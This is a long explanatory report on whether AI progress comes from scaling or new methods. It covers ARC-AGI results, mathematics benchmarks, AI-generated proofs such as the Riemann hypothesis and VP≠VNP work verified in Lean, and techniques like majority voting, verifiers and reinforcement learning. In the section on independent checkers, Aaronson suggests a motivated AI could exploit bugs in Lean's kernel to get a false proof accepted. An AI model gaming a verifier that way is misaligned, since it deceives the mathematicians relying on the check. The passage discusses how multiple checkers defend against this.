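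LeCun remains highly critical of language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling them a dead end in July. He means that they will not lead to human-level intelligence, but he accepts that they are useful and has said that they were becoming "really good at generating code" (The News, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). He also objects that they have no lasting memory of their interactions and do not learn from new experience. Techniques de l'Ingénieur sees a softer position in AMI's plans, which present world models as a complement to language models for harder tasks.

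AMI has raised $1.03 billion, and its first phase will be research. LeCun is therefore arguing that firms are spending most of their money on the wrong objective, not that money is useless. When The News covered the fundraising, he had given no date for AMI's first world model. The weaknesses of language models are evidence that something is missing, but they are weaker evidence that world models will supply it. To show that, a world model would have to do something that a similarly expensive language model can't.

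### Test scores and general ability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of neural networks, has argued since the 1990s that they perform well on cases similar to their training examples and unreliably on cases outside that range. He doubts that rising test scores show how well a language model will do on a job that nobody prepared it for. The model's training text covers so much that most test questions are similar to something in it, so a high score may show mainly that the developers collected the right examples.

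Sutskever told Patel that this can happen even when developers don't intend to cheat. Pretraining uses all the text available, but reinforcement learning requires developers to choose the tasks. They want good results on the day a model comes out, so they take inspiration from the benchmarks. If the model also generalises poorly, its scores will rise faster than its usefulness. Some evidence fits this account. *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2026) reports productivity gains of 14–26% in customer support and software development, but weaker or negative effects in tasks that require more judgment. Those tasks may just be harder, though, so the pattern doesn't prove that developers fitted their models to the tests.

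Marcus's record as a forecaster is mixed. In March 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a year before GPT-4 did far better than its predecessors on a wide range of tests. But the unreliability he complained about has persisted. He also recommended combining neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules. Many AI systems now write and run code or check their proofs in Lean, so he can count some recent progress as support for his view.

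The argument's weakness is that critics can use it to explain away any result. If a model passes a test, they can say that its training must have included something similar. To settle the matter, someone has to design a test on which preparation helps little, and publish it before the models pass it.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, designed such a test in 2019. In his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can give a system as much skill as they like. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made from small grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of grids, and one rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has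 to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour yellow every area fully enclosed by green.

Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers helps little. The rules involve only simple ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and most people can solve many of the puzzles without practice. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the official tests on puzzles it doesn't publish.

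ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format with harder rules. The foundation kept only tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to explore, discover the goal and then reach it. The score also depends on how many actions this takes. People can solve all the games.

| Version | Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
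|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | Direct answers |
| 1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | Direct answers |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7% | Reasoning, 6 samples per puzzle |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 87.5% | Reasoning, 1,024 samples per puzzle |
| 1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | Reasoning |
| 2 | March 2025 | Best models at release | Below 5% | Reasoning |
| 2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | Reasoning |
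| 2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | Reasoning |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Best model at release |
| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Verified by the foundation |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Foundation's standard software |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Software using OpenAI's features for managing context |

*Selected ARC-AGI results, from the ARC Prize Foundation's published figures.*

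People who expect spending to overcome these obstacles can point out that Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to resist scaling, and that heavily funded companies have nearly mastered the first version and made rapid progress on the others. ARC-AGI is better evidence than most of the examples people give, because nobody picked it in hindsight as an obstacle that had been overcome.

Those who stress research can point to when scores rose on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. From 2020 to 2024, developers greatly increased the scale of pretraining, but the score rose by only five points. It jumped with o3, an OpenAI model trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and credited the new approach, since enlarging the old models had achieved so little. He also said that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed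 some very easy puzzles.

Once the method existed, more computing power improved o3's score, but it took 172 times as much to cut the share of failed puzzles roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. The rules allow this, but it makes the score a less pure measure of how the model handles unfamiliar problems.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the third version raise a similar question. The foundation published both on the same day and treats the lower score, 62.7%, as the figure to compare with other models. Changes to the software around the model, including how it kept track of a long game, raised the other score by 37 points. These changes are neither scaling nor a new way of learning, though OpenAI paid engineers to develop the features involved.

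Neither the foundation nor Marcus accepted that these results made Astra an AGI. Chollet had set his standard before these results. He said in December 2024 that AGI would be here when it became impossible to devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, it matters how long each new version of the test stays hard for AI. It took about five years for a general-purpose model to pass 50% on ARC-AGI-1, about nine months on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3.

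## How far have models come in mathematics?

Mathematics gives the clearest record of how quickly AI models have improved, because most answers are either right or wrong and experts broadly agree on which problems are hard. In 2021 the best language models got nearly half of a set of school word problems wrong. By November 2026 models were proving conjectures that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades.

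### From word problems to research questions

GSM8K, a test that OpenAI published in 2021, has about 8,500 school word problems that each take a few steps of arithmetic. A typical problem might be to work out how many bags a baker fills if she makes 36 rolls, sells a third of them and packs the rest in bags of four. The MATH test, from the same year, has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. Its creators reported that a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

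The AIME is a three-hour, 15-question American contest for students who did well in an earlier round. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. On all three tests a computer marks only the final answer, so a model can score points with faulty reasoning.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires contestants to write proofs. They get six problems over two days, each worth seven points, and a solution can run to several pages, as Scientific American explains. In 2024 two Google DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of a gold medal. But people had first translated the problems into formal languages by hand, and the programs took up to three days on some of them, while students get four and a half hours a day.

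In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems in ordinary language and under the contest's rules, The Decoder reports. Former medallists marked its proofs for OpenAI. Critics said the company had disclosed too little about the model's training and cost. A Google DeepMind model got the same score that year, and the contest's graders marked its work, so the evidence that models can reach this score doesn't come only from OpenAI.

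FrontierMath, a test run by Epoch AI, goes beyond contest mathematics. Research mathematicians wrote the 50 original problems in Tier 4, its hardest level, which could take a specialist weeks to solve. Each answer is a number or other mathematical object that a program can check, so here too a model can get credit without proving that its answer is correct.

| Test | Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
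|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2021 | GPT-3 | 55% | A verifier chose among 100 answers |
| GSM8K | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 92% | |
| MATH | 2021 | GPT-2 | 6.9% | |
| MATH | June 2022 | Minerva | 50.3% | Most common of many answers |
| MATH | September 2024 | o1 | 94.8% | 500 of the test problems |
| AIME 2024 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 12% | |
| AIME 2024 | September 2024 | o1 | 74% | One answer per question |
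| AIME 2025 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 100% | No outside tools |
| IMO 2024 | July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 of 42 points | Up to three days |
| IMO 2025 | July 2025 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind models | 35 of 42 points each | Contest time limits |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% | Original 50 problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original problems |
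| FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected set of 43 problems |

*Selected mathematics scores, from figures published by the developers and Epoch AI.*

In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison quoted an OpenAI researcher who pointed out that AI companies were still using GSM8K to present new models in 2024. The researcher added that o1 thought for seconds, while the new Olympiad model thought for hours.

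Some of the gains in the table are based on scores from different sets of questions. For a 2023 study, OpenAI moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into its training data and kept 500 for testing. Other developers then adopted the smaller set. The AIME has new questions every year, so memorised answers are less useful until the questions and solutions appear online.

FrontierMath changed the most. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the original Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can't explain most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%, because a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old set even if 42% of the official Tier 4 answers had been wrong. OpenAI, which made Astra, also funded the benchmark and has access to many of its problems and solutions, though Epoch has withheld some. According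 to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Astra later solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

### Open problems from May to October 2026

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, came close to ruling out memorisation in this way. Leading experts had answered its ten research questions but not published the answers, and at least a couple of the questions had been open for years, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). OpenAI thought at least five of its model's ten attempts were probably correct.

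On 20 May an internal OpenAI model answered a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. Given n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a well-chosen grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. The model disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements with n^(1+δ) pairs for one fixed δ, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ could be 0.014. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, and nine of them signed a 19-page companion paper.

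In August OpenAI published ten more results, each of which resolved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. By then OpenAI was relying on Lean rather than a panel of readers to check its proofs. The same month, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a new related result, which two Anthropic mathematicians examined and Lean confirmed. The hypothesis was "no closer to being solved", according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

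#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Institute's prize problems asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can break down in a finite time. In September OpenAI published a 166-page proof that such a flow can break down if a smooth outside force acts on it. The institute's official statement of the problem counts such an example as a solution. But choosing the force makes a breakdown easier to construct, and the case without a force was still open when the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) described the result in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. He wrote that an OpenAI model had apparently verified the proof in Lean and that probably nobody had yet read and understood it. He put the computing cost at $15 million or more.

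The approach came from two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were also building on it, and they dispute OpenAI's account of who contributed what. On 20 November they announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI.

#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Other news reports give the same number, so it is a better figure than Understanding AI's count of 706 results. Neither figure is the number of problems solved. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, and a single family can include a main result, its consequences and other proofs of it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes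 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model produced something OpenAI considered worth publishing about 9% of the time. The rate of complete solutions must be lower, because some families contain only partial progress. OpenAI says the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its top subscription service.

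The claims included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the approximate answers from known methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Another manuscript proved that the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine singled out this AI proof because experts had worked through it.

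OpenAI had fully verified only about half of the other results before publication, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Within a day the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

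OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but it didn't publish the prompts or the computing power used for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. His warning is about how the model found the proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not how many attempts or how much human help it took.

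### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) describes it as the claim that the number of primes up to n stays close to the number expected if each whole number x had a 1/ln x chance of being prime. For n = 1 million, this rule gives about 78,630 primes, and the true number is 78,498. Under the hypothesis, the error never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 in this example. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

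On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and a proof written in Lean. He also claimed a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that mathematicians often use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for a broader family of functions, which the proof does not cover.

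#### Alpöge's idea and Claude's part

The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which involves counting the points on a curve. The method uses a polynomial that equals zero at every point to be counted, with each point a root repeated m times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repetitions, so there can be at most d/m points, and a larger m gives a tighter limit. The usual test for a repeated root is to differentiate the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

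Alpöge's first idea was to combine two techniques in a simplified setting, where the combination gave a very simple proof of a weaker relative of the hypothesis. According to his letter, quoted by thezvi, he then guided Claude to a more general setting with a similar structure. He and Claude tried chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. Each lift would take the place of one repetition of a root.

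For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested making the chain √X lifts long. Alpöge says Claude made dozens of such contributions and "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline of the work covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. It begins with one of the results in OpenAI's release, so the proof drew on a competitor's published work.

nasqret (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides the finished argument into three parts. The chains of lifts and a great deal of other number theory establish that certain sums over the primes up to x stay below x raised to a power only just above ½, on stretches of numbers as far out as one likes. A zero with real part greater than ½ would break this limit, so there can't be one. The zeta function also has a symmetry that pairs every zero to the right of the line with one to the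 left, so all of these zeros must lie on the line itself. The limit on the sums is the hard part, and the other two steps use well-understood methods.

#### What independent checkers confirmed

Anthropic had already announced in September that Claude had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, largely on its own, in a project of some 13 million lines. The Riemann proof was longer, at 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge wrote that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later said this was a joke and apologised, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

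Lean's kernel, a small program, tests every step against fixed logical rules. But people still have to make sure that the theorem at the end is the Riemann hypothesis and that nothing is missing. On 21 November the volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

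- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Lean's official kernel and several separately written checkers had accepted the exported proof.

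According to Maier, the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and has no placeholders for missing steps. Some of the slowest checks were still running on 22 November, but none had rejected it.

The checkers could still have a flaw. Aaronson notes that bugs in Lean's kernel have in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a weakness. Using several checkers makes that much less likely, because a false proof would have to get past all of them. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Aaronson said on 20 November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, although several results without one had been wrong.

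#### A shorter proof

Volunteers tried to shorten the code by deleting whatever the final theorem didn't use, but this removed only about 8%, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two complete rewrites, both written by Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. Sernau said he had expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications across all of it, and then condensed it again. Some sections needed completely new arguments.

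The original code took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the new, shorter version takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer. Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran software checks on the new version, which found no errors.

On 29 November Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to another family of zeta functions. That result is less secure because it assumes three theorems from earlier work. Checkers still had to confirm that Axiom had stated them correctly, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

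#### The prize, the cost and a rival draft

The Clay Institute has not decided whether to give Alpöge its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). As of December, no journal had published a complete human-readable account, so the institute's two-year waiting period had not begun.

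Anthropic has not disclosed how much computing power the proof took, and Alpöge's announcement described the version of Claude only as internal, so outsiders can't say whether the proof cost more or less than OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which gave the company an interest in good news, but anyone can repeat the Lean checks.

The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has drafted a different proof without using AI. He had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's release, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced it a few hours after. Masullo says the 940-page manuscript is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can repair it, the Riemann hypothesis will be a problem that a person could have solved at about the same time without the spending on AI.

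### VP and VNP

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows of a 2 × 2 grid are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a large grid, both are sums of an enormous number of products. Mathematicians know an efficient way to calculate the determinant but have never found one for the permanent.

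Valiant conjectured that no procedure built from additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent of an n × n grid in a number of steps that stays below some fixed power of n. VP is roughly the class of formulas that such procedures can calculate efficiently. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent, so mathematicians write the conjecture as VP ≠ VNP.

Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two companies proved slightly different results. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps is at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c and large n, and OpenAI's gives the same formula with 5/4 in place of 4/3. No fixed power n^k is enough, because n^k equals exp(k log n) and c(log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k log n for any k. The exact difficulty remains unknown, since the best known method takes about 2^n steps, far more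 than either bound. The proofs do not cover number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the permanent and the determinant are the same.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supplied Lean proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Three independently written checkers have accepted Anthropic's proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. But Anthropic says in its documentation that "No human mathematician has checked the proof", as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports. Neither proof settles the more famous P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford thinks settling it will probably need new approaches, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*.

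A day later OpenAI published proofs about two of the most common calculations in computing. One shows that the work needed to multiply two n × n grids of numbers grows as n^2.25 at best. At that rate, doubling n would multiply the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in schools. The other shows that the Fourier transform, which computers use to process sound and images, needs only about n√(log n) steps instead of n log n. OpenAI put the main claims of both papers into Lean. Whether either method saves time in practice will depend on how well it runs on real hardware.

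### Proofs that nobody understands

Many mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty that a statement is true. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, looked at OpenAI's proof on the night of its release. The proof has a Lean certificate, but in a message quoted by her husband in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She also complained that it relied on earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't apply.

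When Maier described the Riemann proof, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end either. Alpöge had warned in a footnote that his account of Claude's parts came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said he was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

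The objection is partly about what mathematicians hoped to gain from a proof. Terence Tao of UCLA said in March that they prize problems like this one because solving them should require new mathematics or a new link between distant subjects. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile expects a correct proof to complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, but only once people understand it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Thousands of published results assume some form of the hypothesis, and those that need only the version Alpöge proved no longer depend on an unproved assumption, even if people don't yet understand the proof.

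People have started to work out what the Riemann proof means, mostly with help from AI. Rubinstein has explained the central argument in 15 steps and written a 265-page account that is still incomplete. Two other projects have produced accounts of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, but no independent mathematician has reviewed either in full. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

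Mathematical work can go faster when experts treat a model's proof as a first draft. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the network of lowest total weight that connects a set of points. It runs in time proportional to the size of the input and makes no random choices. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades. The three say that a version of Astra generated the main ideas, and that they checked, simplified and clarified the proof before publishing it.

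## Did compute or new methods produce the gains in mathematics?

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the MATH test and estimated how much scaling alone would raise scores on it. It compared GPT-2 models of different sizes, trained on competition problems. The model with 0.1 billion parameters got 5.4% of the test problems right and the one with 1.5 billion got 6.9%, a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, scoring 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, or about 10³⁵ parameters. The paper called this impractical and said strong results would probably need new algorithms.

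In June 2022 Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% with 540 billion parameters, more than 10²³ times fewer than the estimate. The estimate assumed that methods would stay the same, so this result doesn't refute it, but it does make Minerva a good case for separating the effects of size and method.

### What Minerva changed

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues built Minerva from PaLM, a general language model that Google had already trained (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022). The largest PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH. Extending the GPT-2 trend to PaLM's size gives about 10%, so the 2021 estimate was roughly right about the effect of size. The close match is partly luck, because the two groups trained and tested their models differently.

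The Google researchers then trained PaLM further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, cleaned so that the formulas stayed intact. The largest model processed 26 billion tokens of this material, about 3% of the 780 billion in PaLM's original training, and its score rose from 8.8% to 33.6%. They also had the model write 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, which raised the score to 50.3%.

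Memorised answers don't seem to explain the gain. The researchers searched the mathematical web pages for 100 problems that a smaller Minerva solved very consistently and found none of them. That model's accuracy also showed no clear drop when they changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% |
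| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% |

*MATH scores with one answer per problem.*

Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on mathematical text. The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM with about a sixtieth of the parameters, but size still mattered. The largest Minerva scored 32 points more than the smallest PaLM. Greater size alone added 7 points, the text alone added 13, and the other 12 appeared only when Google combined the two. Measured as a ratio, however, the text improved the small model's score more than the large model's, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between size and text.

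Minerva is evidence that scaling alone was not enough. Even at the fastest rate of improvement among the PaLM models, reaching 40% would have taken several million times as many parameters. But the work was hardly the basic research that Sutskever and LeCun have in mind. The researchers kept PaLM's design and training objective, chose better training text and took the most common answer from many attempts. They finished within 15 months of the 2021 estimate, using a very large model that their employer had already paid for.

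### Writing out the steps

Minerva also relied on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its working before it answers. A language model does about the same amount of calculation for every token, so it can do little work on a long problem if it has to answer immediately. Writing out the working lets it use each line to calculate the next. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight examples of written-out reasoning before each question. This more than doubled the GSM8K scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models without any further training.

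Extra calculation alone doesn't explain the gain. In one experiment, models wrote a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. The models did more calculation but scored about the same as when they answered directly. Writing the reasoning after the answer didn't help either.

The method worked only on models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. Hendrycks and colleagues had found the same thing in 2021, when writing out the steps lowered GPT-2's score from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that early mistakes derailed the rest of the solution. The method cost almost nothing to use, but it required a very large model that someone had to pay for first.

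Extra training can partly make up for a smaller size. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model with 6 billion parameters on thousands of worked solutions. It scored 20.6% on GSM8K when it wrote out its working, and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer.

### Choosing among many answers

Majority voting, which produced Minerva's last 17 points, works because there are usually many ways to get a problem wrong and few ways to get it right. Even if a model is right only 30% of the time, the correct answer can still win the vote if no single wrong answer comes up as often. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had PaLM write 40 solutions to each GSM8K problem, and voting on the answers raised its score from 56.5% to 74.4%. The same method added only 3 points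 for a 20-billion-parameter model that started at 4.1%.

The benefit of extra votes soon levels off. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that voting among 64 solutions gave 97% of the accuracy possible with a much larger number. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, so it can't pick the best of 40 essays.

A trained verifier can pick out a correct answer even when most attempts agree on a wrong one. Cobbe and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, built theirs in three steps:

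1. They trained a model, the generator, on about 7,500 word problems with solutions.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each of these problems, and a program marked each solution by its final answer.
3. They trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate from these marked examples how likely a solution is to be correct.

For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier ranked them. Choosing the top-ranked solution improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The researchers estimated that a model without a verifier would need 10¹⁶ parameters to score 80% on GSM8K. Minerva later scored 78.5% with 540 billion parameters and majority voting.

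With the 6-billion-parameter verifier, results improved as the number of attempts per problem rose to 400, then got worse, probably because the extra attempts included more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. A flawed verifier therefore limits what a firm can gain by paying for more attempts.

Minerva's results give an idea of how much a better verifier could add. When the 62-billion-parameter version made 256 attempts at each MATH problem, at least one attempt reached the right answer on 84.5% of the problems. Some of those attempts used faulty reasoning, but the researchers estimated that the model found a sound solution to more than 68% of the problems. Majority voting got only 43.4%, so the model produced many correct solutions that voting failed to select.

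### Training on checked attempts

The next large gain came from using automatic checks during training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reports that, with one attempt per question on the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 averaged 74%. Taking the majority answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scoring model to choose from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%, so most of the improvement over GPT-4o didn't require repeated attempts. But OpenAI has not published o1's full training method or its cost, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the method from that of extra compute.

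DeepSeek, a Chinese company, provided a cleaner comparison in January 2025. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to make R1-Zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek showed this model no human examples of reasoning. DeepSeek used programs to reward the model for matching the right answer, passing software tests and using the required format.

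For each problem, the model wrote a group of solutions. DeepSeek's training algorithm, called GRPO, then gave each solution a score:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a problem and 4 are correct. A correct solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct solutions a score of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

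DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to more than 70% during reinforcement learning. This training used about 4% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, according to the company. Both scores come from the same base model, so a larger network or more pretraining can't explain the difference.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company corrected this in the finished model, R1. The company collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected answers, including some to questions that needed little reasoning.

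A language model translated large numbers of problems into Lean for Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which searched for proofs or disproofs by proposing steps and exploring the promising ones. Lean checked the results, and AlphaProof trained on the successful proofs. Translation errors did little harm, since a mistranslated problem can still be a useful exercise. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems.

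For each of those three, AlphaProof generated variations on the problem and trained on them for two to three days. This partly avoids GRPO's difficulty with problems that a model never solves, because a system that always fails on the original problem may solve some easier variations and learn enough from them to solve the original. DeepMind was using compute to improve AlphaProof's chance of success as well as to make more attempts.

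| Change | Test | Score before | Score after | Extra resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model (Minerva 8B to 540B) | MATH | 14.1% | 33.6% | 63 times the parameters |
| Mathematical text (PaLM 540B) | MATH | 8.8% | 33.6% | 3% more training tokens |
| Majority voting (Minerva 540B) | MATH | 33.6% | 50.3% | 64 answers per problem |
| Majority voting (PaLM 540B) | GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% | 40 answers per problem |
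| Reinforcement learning (R1-Zero) | AIME 2024 | 15.6% | Over 70% | About 4% of pretraining GPU-hours |
| Trained scoring model (o1) | AIME 2024 | 74% | 93% | 1,000 answers per problem |

*Effects of individual changes, from the developers' published figures.*

### How a verifier turns money into solutions

A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance of solving the problem within 100 independent attempts, provided a verifier can pick out a correct solution. The average cost of a solution is the cost of each attempt divided by the success rate. At $300 an attempt and a 2% success rate, that is $15,000.

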